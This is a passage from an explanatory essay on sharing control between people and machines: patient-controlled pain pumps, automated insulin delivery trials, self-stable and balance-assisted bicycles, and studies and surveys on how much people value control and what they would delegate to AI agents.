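Letting the patient request doses while the pump adjusts them to the patient's breathing divides the work sensibly, since the patient feels the pain and a sensor can measure breathing. If the pump withheld doses whenever breathing had slowed, it could also protect a sleeping patient when a relative presses the button. But adaptive dosing makes it harder to learn what the button does. A patient who gets 1 mg from every press soon learns how much relief to expect, but may not know whether to press again if the doses vary.

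Central monitoring of button presses can't show why a patient never presses, so someone still has to check on the patient. *Analgesia quality index improves the quality of postoperative pain management* points out that such a patient may have little pain, may be dangerously sedated, or may not have understood the button.

Most of the evidence is about the third design. McNicol, Ferguson and Hudcova (2015) pooled 49 randomised trials in *Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia*, a review for the medical research network Cochrane. In these trials, 1,725 patients had a button and 1,687 received opioids in other ways, such as from a nurse on request.

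| Outcome | With a button | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the first 24 hours, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 9 points lower | – |
| Satisfied patients | 81% | 61% |
| Opioid use in the first 24 hours, as intravenous morphine | 7 mg more | – |
| Itching | 15% | 8% |

Other side effects were about equally common in both groups, and patients with a button didn't go home any sooner. McNicol and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate to low quality.

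The difference in satisfaction is more striking than the small difference in pain. Patients may value the control itself, as those who triggered their own heart shocks seemed to. They may also like not having to call a nurse, or be pleased to have the newer treatment, since it is hard to hide from them whether they have a working button.

*The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids*, however, cites another meta-analysis of trials in adults, which found that the button relieved pain no better than intravenous opioids given by nurses. *Oral Versus Patient-Controlled Opioids Analgesia for Total Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, by Kahlon, Dhillon and colleagues, pooled nine trials with 726 patients and found little or no difference in pain at rest between the button and opioids taken by mouth. A ward where nurses come quickly may relieve pain about as well without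 a pump. Patients like the button, which is a stronger argument for it than pain relief.

### Automated insulin delivery

Most patients need a pain pump for only a few days, but type 1 diabetes lasts for life. People with the disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Over years, high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Low glucose is more urgent because it can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Doctors usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L), and a level below 54 mg/dL is seriously low. They measure success by time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose stays within the target range.

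An automated system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and a program that often runs on a phone. Day and night, the program repeatedly reads the sensor, forecasts where glucose is heading, and adjusts the insulin. Suppose the reading is 160 mg/dL and rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. At that rate, glucose would reach 220 in half an hour. Insulin already in the body should lower that by 40, so the forecast is 180, which is 75 above a target of 105. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, closing that gap takes 1.5 units. A cautiously designed program delivers only part of that dose and recalculates a few minutes later. Real programs apply the same principle with more detailed models.

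Designers automated insulin delivery in stages. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes pumps that could automatically stop insulin when they predicted low glucose but could not add it, followed by systems that also added insulin when they predicted high glucose. Most systems in use today are hybrids, which adjust the background supply of insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce meals, usually by entering the amount of carbohydrate and approving a dose.

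Users also control insulin pumps through settings. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* describes CamAPS FX, a phone app from the British company CamDiab that adjusts insulin every 8 to 12 minutes. Its standard target is 105 mg/dL, but users can choose any target from 80 to 198 and vary it through the day in periods as short as half an hour. Someone who fears low glucose at night, for example, can set a higher target for those hours and sleep while the app makes dozens of adjustments.

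### Why users announce meals

Insulin from a pump acts more slowly than food. Bread or juice can raise glucose within 15 minutes, but insulin delivered under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. Users therefore try to take insulin before they eat. A program that has to detect the meal from rising glucose can't respond until after the user has started eating.

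*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of programs that handle unannounced meals. The programs typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal, which puts them 40 to 55 minutes behind a user who takes insulin 15 minutes before eating.

The median program detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were correct. For someone who eats 21 meals a week, such a program would miss two or three meals and falsely detect one or two. This is a rough estimate because the two medians come from varied studies, many of which used simulated patients.

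A program that waits for clearer evidence of a meal makes fewer false detections but delivers the insulin even later. A false detection is dangerous because the pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what is already under the skin. That insulin will keep lowering glucose, and the user may have to eat sugar. Some experimental systems can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, which lets them deliver insulin more aggressively. Other programs respond to rising glucose, whatever the cause, without trying to identify meals.

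### Trials of hybrid and fully automatic systems

Hybrid systems have helped even very young children. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues with 102 children aged two to five. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 57% to 69% with a hybrid system and from 55% to 56% with standard care, which included a glucose sensor. The adjusted difference was about three hours a day. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, a meta-analysis of 37 trials, found an average time in range of 71% in studies of adults and 64% in studies of children and adolescents.

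Newer trials test what happens when users stop announcing meals. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had 73 adults use the same system for 12 weeks, then randomly assigned half to stop announcing meals for another 12 (*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*). Bellini (2026) reports the first human trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, in which 24 adults spent three weeks each announcing every meal, announcing none, and announcing when they chose (*Diabetes Dialogue*). Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of CamAPS HX, a fully automatic system, with 24 adolescents whose average glucose was above the recommended level (*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*).

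| Trial | Time in range without announcing meals | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, adults | 66% | 69% announcing meals |
| Vivera, adults | 74% | 82% announcing every meal; 77% announcing at will |
| CamAPS HX, adolescents | 45% | 32% with an ordinary pump and a glucose sensor |

After adjustment for participants' earlier results, time in range in the first trial was 2.2 percentage points (about half an hour a day) lower without meal announcements. The true effect could be a loss of as much as an hour and a half a day or a small gain. In the Vivera trial, never announcing meals reduced time in range by about two hours a day. It didn't increase serious lows, since glucose was below 54 mg/dL for only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time in every phase, or about three or four minutes a day.

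The Vivera participants were already skilled at managing their diabetes and had spent about 83% of their time in range with an older hybrid system, so they had a lot to lose by no longer announcing meals. The adolescents had much more to gain, and one admitted to sneaking food without entering it. A person's miss rate therefore matters here, as it does in Sheridan and Parasuraman's calculation. But the adolescents' usual pumps weren't automated, so their trial can't show whether they would have done better still with a hybrid system.

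Trials in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly, also favour full automation over conventional treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial with 26 adults who needed dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 53% of the time with a fully automatic system and 38% with their usual insulin, and it was low slightly less often with the automatic system. One participant had a severe low during the automatic period, but while the program wasn't running.

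### What teenagers gained and gave up

Kadiyala and colleagues interviewed 12 participants in the adolescent trial, who all said that diabetes took less effort, mainly because they no longer had to count carbohydrates or dose for meals. One told friends, "I'm not really diabetic at the moment." Some slept better or found it easier to go out with friends.

Others complained that the system was slow to bring down high glucose after meals, and that it could stay high for most of an afternoon. Some ate more unhealthy food because they expected the pump to deal with it, while others became more careful because they knew the pump was slow. A couple of users resented an urgent alarm for low glucose that they couldn't switch off.

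The participants still had some control. A "Boost" function made the system deliver insulin more aggressively for a while, and "Ease Off" made it more cautious. Interviewees typically used Boost two or three times a week, often after something sugary, and those who used Ease Off used it mainly for exercise. These functions let them give the system information they had without calculating a dose.

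Some users took up to two weeks to readjust to their old pumps, and their glucose became more erratic because they forgot to dose for meals. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills seems to apply after only eight weeks of automation, which matters for anyone whose sensor or pump might fail.

The questionnaire results were less favorable than the interviews. Scores for diabetes distress and fear of low glucose were somewhat better with the automatic system, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

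### Systems that users built themselves

People with diabetes and their families built automated systems years before any company sold one. They connected existing pumps and sensors to small computers, and later to phones, and shared the code under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". Their best-known program, OpenAPS, is the basis of the app that Wilkinson and colleagues tested.

At first these systems also needed users to announce meals. Users asked for better control after eating, so the developers added frequent small doses that respond quickly to an unexpected rise in blood sugar. Some users adjusted their settings until they could stop announcing meals. Others enter a rough estimate, or take a small dose at the start of a meal and leave the rest to the program. Users can choose a different method for each meal.

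According to Lal and colleagues, OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system. Commercial systems restrict settings for simplicity, and many companies keep their algorithms secret. The builders wanted a machine to make more of the minute-by-minute decisions, but by rules they chose themselves. In this case automation and human control both increased, because users exercised their control in advance.

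To use this freedom well, people need to know enough about both diabetes and the program to choose good settings, and few doctors have been trained to help. Most of these systems have no regulatory approval, and users with a problem turn to online forums instead of a company's support line. Lal and colleagues argue that users don't need a technical background, and many have managed without one. Their review is sympathetic, and one of them, Dana Lewis, is affiliated with OpenAPS, but they discuss these difficulties frankly.

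When the system handles meals automatically, users still have to tell it about exercise, which can make insulin work much more strongly. They may forget because they rarely have to tell it anything else, and some may exercise less to avoid the trouble.

### Full automation as an option

A commercial product followed in 2026. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced European approval in January, and in March the company introduced the algorithm as CamAPS Liberty, a mode users can switch on in its existing hybrid app. Diabetes Times' *CamAPS Liberty* (2026) presents it as a way to pause carbohydrate counting when daily life is especially demanding. A student might use it during exams, for example. Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* asked how the new mode's results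 compare with those of the standard mode, and what happens if part of the system fails.

In October 2026 Marks and colleagues published a consensus on what a fully automatic system should achieve. According to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, such a system must not require users to announce meals or exercise. Glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time and between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time. The second target roughly corresponds to 70% of the time in the wider range. By that estimate, Vivera met the lowest standard for time in range without meal announcements, and the system in the trial by Wilkinson and colleagues fell slightly short.

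The consensus gives users' own reports as much weight as glucose levels. A system has to reduce distress and improve quality of life for people who were doing badly, without making things worse for those who were doing well. Full automation can also leave users the choice to act. According to HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026), the consensus accepts that some people may still want to dose for meals themselves. In the Vivera trial, participants spent about 40 minutes a day longer in their target glucose range when they announced meals as they chose than when they announced none.

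## Riding a bicycle

People announce meals to an insulin pump to control their glucose, and few would miss the task. Many cyclists, by contrast, enjoy the work a bicycle leaves to them. They choose the route and the speed, supply the power, and keep an unstable vehicle upright with corrections that can't be delayed much more than half a second.

### Staying upright and turning

A bicycle with its handlebars locked straight topples sideways like a broom balanced on its end. Suppose the combined weight of bicycle and rider sits one metre above the ground. After t seconds, a small lean has grown by a factor of

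cosh(t / 0.32)

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and 0.32 is the square root of the height divided by the acceleration of gravity. A lean of 1° becomes 1.2° after 0.2 seconds, 2.5° after half a second and about 11° after a full second.

Riders keep a bicycle from falling over by steering towards the side it is tipping towards. If the bicycle tips right, the rider turns the handlebars right and the wheels roll back under the rider's weight, much as someone balancing a broom moves their hand under it.

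To turn right, a rider first steers briefly left. Going round a bend with a radius of 10 metres at 18 km/h (5 metres per second) requires a lean whose tangent is

v² / gr = 5² / (9.81 × 10) ≈ 0.25

or about 14° to the right. If the rider simply turned the handlebars right, the wheels would move right, out from under the body, and the rider would fall to the left. A slight turn to the left moves the wheels left and tips the rider right. The rider then steers right, into the lean, and holds the curve. This countersteer lasts a fraction of a second, and many people who have cycled all their lives don't know they do it.

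### Bicycles that balance without a rider

A bicycle can make many of these corrections by itself. *Linearized dynamics equations for the balance and steer of a bicycle* (Meijaard and colleagues, 2007) checks more than a century of work on the mathematics and provides a standard example for testing other calculations. The example bicycle, carrying a motionless rider with no hands on the handlebars, is stable between about 15 and 22 km/h. If nudged at these speeds, it wobbles and straightens up. At lower speeds, it weaves from side to side in ever wider swings. At higher speeds, it leans slowly into a tightening curve, which a rider can correct almost without noticing.

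Most explanations of this stability relied on one or both of two effects. A spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope and steers towards the side the bicycle is leaning. The front tyre also touches the ground behind the steering axis, so the wheel trails like a caster on a shopping trolley. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, built a small bicycle that had neither. Extra wheels spinning backwards cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground 4 mm ahead of the steering axis. At speeds above 2.3 metres per second (about 8 km/h), it stayed upright even when someone hit it from the side.

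In this bicycle, the weight attached to the handlebars was lower and further forward than the weight of the frame. The low front part began to fall faster than the frame, just as a short pencil stood on end falls faster than a long broomstick, and this turned the wheel towards the fall. To keep the bicycle upright, the wheel must also turn by the right amount at the right moment. Kooijman and colleagues found no simple explanation for why some designs do this and others don't. Many bicycles with both traditional effects are unstable at every speed.

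Experimental bicycles that can't balance by themselves tend to be hard for people to ride. The manufacturer's choice of frame shape and weight distribution therefore helps the rider throughout a fast ride, without a sensor or computer.

At low speed the rider gets much less of this help. Dialynas, Christoforidis and colleagues (2022), in *Rider control identification in cycling taking into account steering torque feedback*, had 20 young adults ride in a straight line while a cyclist beside them tugged the seat post sideways with a rope. The team built a mathematical model of how the riders responded. Based on earlier research, they assumed delays of 25 milliseconds for feeling the handlebars' position and force, 50 for sensing how fast the bicycle is tipping, and 200 for seeing its lean and direction. With these delays, the model fit the riders' behaviour less well until the team added a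 prediction of what the bicycle was about to do. The improved fit shows how a trained person could balance despite slow senses, though it doesn't prove that the brain makes such predictions.

A cyclist can respond much faster than a driver taking over from an automated car, because the cyclist's hands are already on the handlebars and the cyclist has practised the response thousands of times. So a task can require fast responses without needing a computer. An air bag does need one, because its sensor must detect a crash in less time than the shortest delay in the rider model.

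### Why people like doing the work

Shneiderman puts cycling among the activities that people want to master. Part of the pleasure is the skill. Learners acquire it over days of wobbling, and experienced riders can keep improving on steep descents or rough tracks. Cycling is also exercise, and riders can stop anywhere or take lanes that have no bus route.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, offers an explanation of why such things matter. *Health Promotion as a Motivational Factor in Alpine Cycling* sets out the theory's three basic needs. Autonomy is being able to decide freely what is best for oneself, competence is feeling able to deal with one's surroundings and reach a goal, and relatedness is connection with other people. *Validation of the behavioral regulation in cycling to and from school scale* explains that the theory also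 distinguishes intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because one enjoys it or finds it interesting, from doing it as a means to an end or under pressure. Strong motivation may not lead to lasting behaviour if it comes only from pressure.

Trials have tested whether supporting autonomy makes people more active. *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory*, a review of these trials, describes a 13-week randomised trial by Fortier and colleagues with inactive patients at doctors' practices. Some patients received counselling that encouraged them to find their own reasons and goals, and the others received only brief advice. The counselling increased patients' sense that they were exercising by choice. Among the patients who received counselling, those who felt this most strongly halfway through were the most active at the end. This second result is only a correlation,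 and patients who already found exercise easier may have been more inclined to say they had chosen it.

No one in the trial had to choose between doing a task and giving it to a machine, so the results support the theory's account of motivation more than they support any particular bicycle design. The theory doesn't always support manual control. Balancing a bicycle unaided can satisfy the need for competence, but a rider who freely chooses an electric motor gives up no autonomy and may gain some by reaching places that were previously too far away.

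Many cyclists mainly want to get where they are going. In *The self-selected intensity of physical activity during real-life e-bike commuting*, Riiser, Aadland and Nordengen (2026) asked 19 Norwegians what they saw as the advantages of commuting by electric bicycle. Fourteen ticked that it was cheaper than their previous transport and 14 that it was faster than walking, but only nine ticked that it was fun and seven that it was good exercise. For a commuter who mainly wants to arrive, V, the value of doing the task oneself, may be small, and it may be negative on a steep hill in the rain.

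The objection is stronger for people whose balance or strength is failing. Someone who no longer dares to cycle gets no pleasure from the skill, no exercise and no choice of route. If a motor does part of the balancing, that person can cycle again and regain most of these benefits.

### What each kind of assistance leaves to the rider

| Assistance | What the machine does | What remains for the rider |
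|---|---|---|
| Gears | Exchange force on the pedals for speed of pedalling | All the power, balancing, steering and braking |
| Pedal assistance | Adds power while the rider pedals | Part of the power, and everything else |
| Anti-lock brakes | Release the brake briefly when a wheel is about to lock | Deciding when and how hard to brake |
| Steering assistance | Pushes the handlebars towards a fall | Choosing the direction, and part of the balancing |
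| Self-balancing prototypes | Balance, and in some cases also steer and drive | Anything from choosing the direction to nothing |

Gears change how hard and how fast a rider has to pedal, but they add no energy. With a 40-tooth front chainring, changing from a 20-tooth rear sprocket to a 40-tooth one halves the force needed on the pedals, but the rider has to turn them twice as fast to keep the same speed. The rider usually decides when to shift, though some electric bicycles now shift automatically.

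Anti-lock brakes on a bicycle work much like those in a car, but they also have to keep the rider from going over the handlebars. If the centre of gravity of the bicycle and rider is one metre high and 0.6 metres behind the point where the front tyre touches the road, the rear wheel lifts when the bicycle slows by more than 9.81 × 0.6 = 5.9 metres per second every second. A car with good brakes can slow by about 8. An anti-lock system can release the front brake when it detects from the wheel speeds that the front wheel is locking or the rear wheel has left the ground. It doesn't act on most rides, and it only takes away the rider's ability to brake too hard.

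### Adding power to the pedals

Most European electric bicycles are pedelecs, whose motor helps only while the rider pedals. Norway follows the European Union's limits, which Riiser and colleagues list. The motor may have at most 250 watts of nominal power and must stop helping at 25 km/h. If the rider isn't pedalling, it may push the bicycle only up to 6 km/h, which is useful for setting off or walking the bicycle up a ramp. The rider can still go faster than 25 km/h by leg power alone.

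Riders of electric bikes choose how much help they get from the motor. *Systematic review and meta-analysis evaluating the effects electric bikes have on physiological parameters* (McVicar, Keske and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from Bosch: low assistance adds 40% to the rider's own power, moderate adds 100% and high adds 150% to 250%. If a rider and bicycle together weigh 95 kg, climbing a 5% slope at 15 km/h takes roughly 240 watts, which is hard work for most people. With 150% assistance, the rider supplies 96 watts and the motor 144.

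In the studies that McVicar and colleagues pooled, riders with moderate assistance had a heart rate about 11 beats a minute lower than on an ordinary bicycle and produced 31 watts less power. Twelve of the 14 studies in the review were weak, but it is not surprising that assistance reduces effort.

People still get exercise on an electric bicycle. Riiser and colleagues fitted their 19 commuters with masks that measured oxygen use and had them ride home as usual on their own electric bicycles. On average, the commuters used 5.9 times as much energy as a person at rest, just below the usual threshold of 6 for vigorous activity. They worked hardest uphill, even with the motor. Judged by heart rate, only about 16% of the commute was vigorous, probably because they were fitter than average. Commuting ten minutes each way, five days a week, would provide two-thirds of the minimum exercise that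 the World Health Organization recommends.

McVicar and colleagues found that riding an ordinary bicycle takes about 0.8 more of these units than riding one with moderate assistance. If that difference applied to the Norwegian commuters, they would have to ride an electric bicycle about 14% longer to use as much energy as on an ordinary one. Whether people get more or less exercise with an electric bicycle therefore depends on how much more they ride and how they travelled before. Six of the 19 commuters had previously ridden an ordinary bicycle to work more than four days a week, and five had driven that often.

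People ride more when they have an electric bicycle. *E-bikes and travel behaviour change* (Chevance, Bourne and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies from northern Europe in which people bought or borrowed one. They travelled about 5 km a day further by electric bicycle than people in control groups, and 2.4 km a day less by car. Cycling Weekly's *Study shows e-bike riders exercise less than conventional bike users* describes research in which electric bicycle users were less likely to meet activity targets. But those users were more often older, overweight or in poor health, so many might have exercised even less without a motor.

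An electric motor doesn't seem to make cycling less enjoyable. In a comparison reported by Electrek, a news site on electric transport, riders rated their enjoyment at 4.6 out of 5 on an electric bicycle and 3.8 on an ordinary one. Novelty may explain some of the difference. An article from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre describes a community programme that lent electric bicycles to people who didn't cycle. They liked the company, the fresh air and the small adventures. One participant, who didn't want to sit in a gym, said it was hard to get bored when every ride was different.

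Going faster with less effort is also more dangerous, particularly for young riders. *Electric Scooter and Electric Bicycle Injuries in Children and Adolescents* (2026) describes a comparison of 196 young cyclists at an emergency department, where only those on electric bicycles had the most severe injuries. The motor may not be the only cause, because the electric bicycle riders were almost four years older on average, and in other data people hurt on electric devices wore helmets less often.

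### A motor that helps with balance

*Automatic Bicycle Balance Assistance Reduces Probability of Falling at Low Speeds* (Haitjema, Alizadehsaravi and Moore, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the serious bicycle injuries reported in the Netherlands come from crashes that involve nobody else. Many of these riders lose their balance at low speed, when the bicycle does little to balance itself. Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and the bicycle maker Gazelle have built an electric bicycle with a second motor in the steering column. TU Delft announced in 2019, in *Smart motor in handlebars prevents bicycles from falling over*, that this motor could keep the bicycle stable above 4 km/h.

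A sensor measures how fast the bicycle is tipping, and the motor turns the handlebars towards the fall with a torque of

T = κ(4.7 − v) × (rate of tipping)

where v is the speed in metres per second and κ sets the strength of the assistance. The help is greatest at low speed and fades to nothing at 4.7 metres per second (17 km/h), where the bicycle can balance itself. At 6 km/h, with the stronger of the two settings that the team tested, a bicycle tipping at 10° a second gets a push of about 2.7 newton-metres.

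The motor's torque adds to the rider's own, so this is shared control in the strict sense. The motor's torque can never exceed 7 newton-metres. On handlebars 60 cm wide, a rider can cancel that with a force of about 12 newtons at each hand, about the force needed to hold up a 1.2 kg bag. By comparison, the pilots of the 737 MAX had to pull with more than 90 pounds of force (about 400 newtons) to counter the plane's automation.

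Haitjema and colleagues tested whether the motor prevents falls by putting 26 young adults on a treadmill in safety harnesses and jerking the handlebars with ropes. They first found how strong a jerk made each person fall about half the time. Each rider then faced 20 jerks of around that strength with the motor on and 20 with it off, without knowing which was which. A fall meant putting a foot down or leaving the one-metre-wide belt.

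At 6 km/h the motor roughly halved the odds of falling. A jerk that would cause a fall half the time without the motor would cause one about 35% of the time with it. The motor made hardly any difference when the jerk was so gentle that riders stayed up anyway, or so violent that they fell regardless. At 10 km/h, with a weaker setting and different riders, the odds fell by about a third, but this result was not quite statistically significant. Almost all the falls at that speed happened because the bicycle left the narrow belt, so a wider path might have given a different result.

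Practice helped about as much as the motor. The more jerks riders had already experienced, the less likely they were to fall. At 6 km/h, about a dozen more jerks roughly halved their odds of falling. It is unclear whether this skill would last or would help in a gust of wind on a real road.

The participants were healthy and aged 20 to 36, but the people who most need the motor are older. Older riders have been less enthusiastic about such systems. Hanakam, Wehner and Wrede tested a similar bicycle with 60 people aged 59 to 84 (*The influence of an active steering assistance system on the cyclist's experience*, 2022). At 5 km/h, even the weaker assistance made the bicycle tip about 26% more slowly from side to side, and riders turned the handlebars less. Yet they rated fewer than a quarter of the assisted rides as better than riding without help, and more than 40% as worse. Some felt the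 system was taking control of the steering.

They had no practice ride, so part of the problem may have been surprise. Haitjema and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that their motor makes a slow bicycle react as quickly as an ordinary one does at 25 km/h. In *Effects of Assistance Level and Familiarization on Elderly Riding a Balance Assist Bicycle* (van der Pol, 2026), 31 older people rode the Delft bicycle around a course three times. They grew more comfortable with each ride, including those whose motor was off, so they may have just been getting used to the bicycle or the course. Stronger assistance was also associated with more variation in lean on the curves. A rider has to tip the bicycle to enter a curve, and a motor that responds to any tipping responds to an intended lean as it would to the start of a fall.

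Delta, the university's newspaper, had reported a plan to sell the bicycle in 2021. In November 2025, *Balance Assist Bicycle for Fall Reduction*, a page from mechmotum, the Delft laboratory that develops the bicycle, still described it as a research project.

### Taking over the balancing altogether

Engineers have built bicycles and motorcycles that balance themselves since the 1980s, mostly without a human rider in mind. *Reduced Dynamics and Control for an Autonomous Bicycle* (2021) describes one with a motor for the rear wheel, another for the handlebars and a gyroscope that measures its lean. *Low Cost Autonomous Navigation and Control of a Mechanically Balanced Bicycle* (2016) proposes a self-driving bicycle that a person can easily switch back to ordinary riding.

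A steer-by-wire bicycle lies between these machines and the Delft motor. It has no mechanical link between the handlebars and the front wheel. *Modelling the Human Control of a Steer-by-Wire Bicycle* (Ruttmann, 2025) simulates a design in which the rider's steering goes to a controller, which turns the fork and stabilises the bicycle if necessary. One version replaces the handlebars with a steering wheel like a car's. A rider could then turn the steering wheel right to go right and leave the countersteer to the computer.

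Automatic balancing would change cycling much more than anti-lock brakes do. The rider would still choose the route and could still pedal, but would no longer need to balance, which is the skill that separates riding a bicycle from riding a tricycle. With pedal assistance, the rider still has to balance but gets less exercise, which matters to someone training for a race and much less to someone who used to drive. The Delft motor is meant only to reduce the risk of falling, but it responds to every wobble, so riders feel it even when they are in no danger.

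A steering motor could instead stay idle during small wobbles and push only when a fall is likely, as Auto GCAS waits until a pilot should already have reacted. The treadmill results partly support this, because the motor helped mainly near the limit of what riders could handle. But a late push would have to be stronger, and it might startle an older rider enough to cause a fall. A simpler solution is to let riders adjust the assistance or switch it off. An off switch is easier to justify here than for a car's emergency braking, because a cyclist who turns off the balance motor mostly endangers themselves.

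## What people want to keep doing themselves

Some of the older cyclists who tried assisted steering disliked it because the motor seemed to be taking control of the handlebars. They may have valued control for its own sake, which would be part of V, the value of doing a task oneself. Or they may just have expected to make more mistakes with the motor on, which a trial can check.

### Paying to keep control

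Economists separate the two motives by making control cost money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired participants as a principal and an agent, with a project that paid both more if it succeeded. Whoever ran the project decided how much effort to put in and chose between two versions, which could favour either the principal or the agent. More effort cost more but raised the chance of success. The principal started with the right to run the project and had to set a minimum effort for handing it over. The agent took over if they planned to put in at least that much.

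At that minimum, keeping the right and handing it over should seem equally good to the principal. Each option is then a lottery with known odds and payoffs. Later, the principals put a price on both lotteries, with no mention of the agent or the project. Suppose a principal prices the lottery from keeping control at 100 and the one from delegating at 117. Since the two options seemed equally good during the game, having the right to decide must have been worth 17. The actual gap averaged 16.7%. It appeared across ten versions of the game with different payoffs and grew with the amount of money at stake.

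Distrust of the agent can't explain this, because the agent took over only after committing to enough effort. Dislike of risk can't either, because both prices already reflect it. The main alternative explanation is that principals made mistakes. Naming a minimum effort is unfamiliar, and someone who accidentally set it too high would appear to be paying for control. But if the mistakes were random, principals should have set it too low about as often as too high, and Bartling and colleagues found that people who valued control highly in one game tended to do so in the others. A misunderstanding shared by most principals would be harder to rule out.

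In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely they and their partner were to be right. If they had followed their own estimates and cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to bet on themselves.

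Overconfidence could also explain this result, since people who overrate their own knowledge will bet on it. Using participants' own estimates largely deals with this, because overconfidence raises the 56.4% too. An earlier draft of *The Control Premium* shows how much overconfidence matters. Participants there were 20% more likely to bet on themselves than people with accurate estimates would have been, and a wish for control was needed to explain only about a third of that gap.

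People may be satisfied with very little control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict how students would rank on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Just under half chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast a little, whether the limit was two, five or ten percentiles.

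Some participants may have wanted to improve the forecasts by correcting the model's worst errors. But an adjustment of two percentiles does little for a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, and anyone who wanted accuracy should have found ten percentiles much more attractive than two. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people in such experiments want to have contributed to the result. A designer could satisfy that wish by allowing an adjustment too small to do harm, but the same trick could also persuade people to accept a machine that they had good reason to refuse.

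In all three experiments, control meant influence over a payoff or a forecast. None measured the pleasure of doing a job well, which may be a larger part of V for someone who has spent years learning the job.

### The Human Agency Scale

Surveys about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, deal more directly with ordinary work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations and asked 52 AI experts to rate what the technology could do. Both groups used a five-step Human Agency Scale, which measures how much a person has to be involved in a task.

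| Level | What the AI agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Handles the whole task | Nothing |
| H2 | Handles nearly all of it | Gives a little input, which improves the result |
| H3 | Works as an equal partner | Works as an equal partner; together they do better than either alone |
| H4 | Can't finish the task without help | Supplies input that the task requires |
| H5 | Can't function by itself | Stays involved throughout |

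The ten levels of automation describe what the computer does, whereas this scale describes what the person contributes. A higher level isn't meant to be better.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 27% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5%, and a lower one for the remaining quarter. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose equal partnership. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose H5. Experts thought AI could handle most tasks by itself in 16 occupations, including computer programming, proofreading and travel booking.

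Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers the "desired" level, but the survey asked how much collaboration a task would need. A worker who enjoys a task but thinks AI could do it alone should answer H1. So part of the gap is probably a disagreement about what AI can do. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed worries or other negative feelings. Their most common reason was doubt about whether AI was accurate or capable (45%), followed by fear of losing their jobs (23%) and AI's lack of human qualities (16%). The experts agreed with one another only moderately. Their ratings also date from early 2025, so experts today would probably put more tasks at H1.

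Workers also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would want AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46% of tasks. The most common reason for favouring automation was that it would free time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17% of tasks. One wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "no content creation."

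### Nine areas of life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, extended this question to life outside work. They asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents, five in each of nine areas. Each person was given one randomly chosen use per area and rated how much of the task AI should do, from none (0) to all (4).

| Area | Average answer |
|---|---|
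| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The averages are close together except at the bottom. In almost a third of the answers on mental health, people wanted no AI at all, compared with a tenth of those on travel. People were most clearly divided on personal finance, where 19% wanted no AI and 17% wanted AI to do everything. A level of automation chosen to suit the average person would suit neither group.

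Learning ranks high, which is surprising because people often value learning for its own sake. But these respondents also said learning tasks required a lot of collaboration with the AI. Someone who wants a program to plan lessons and track progress still expects to do the learning themselves.

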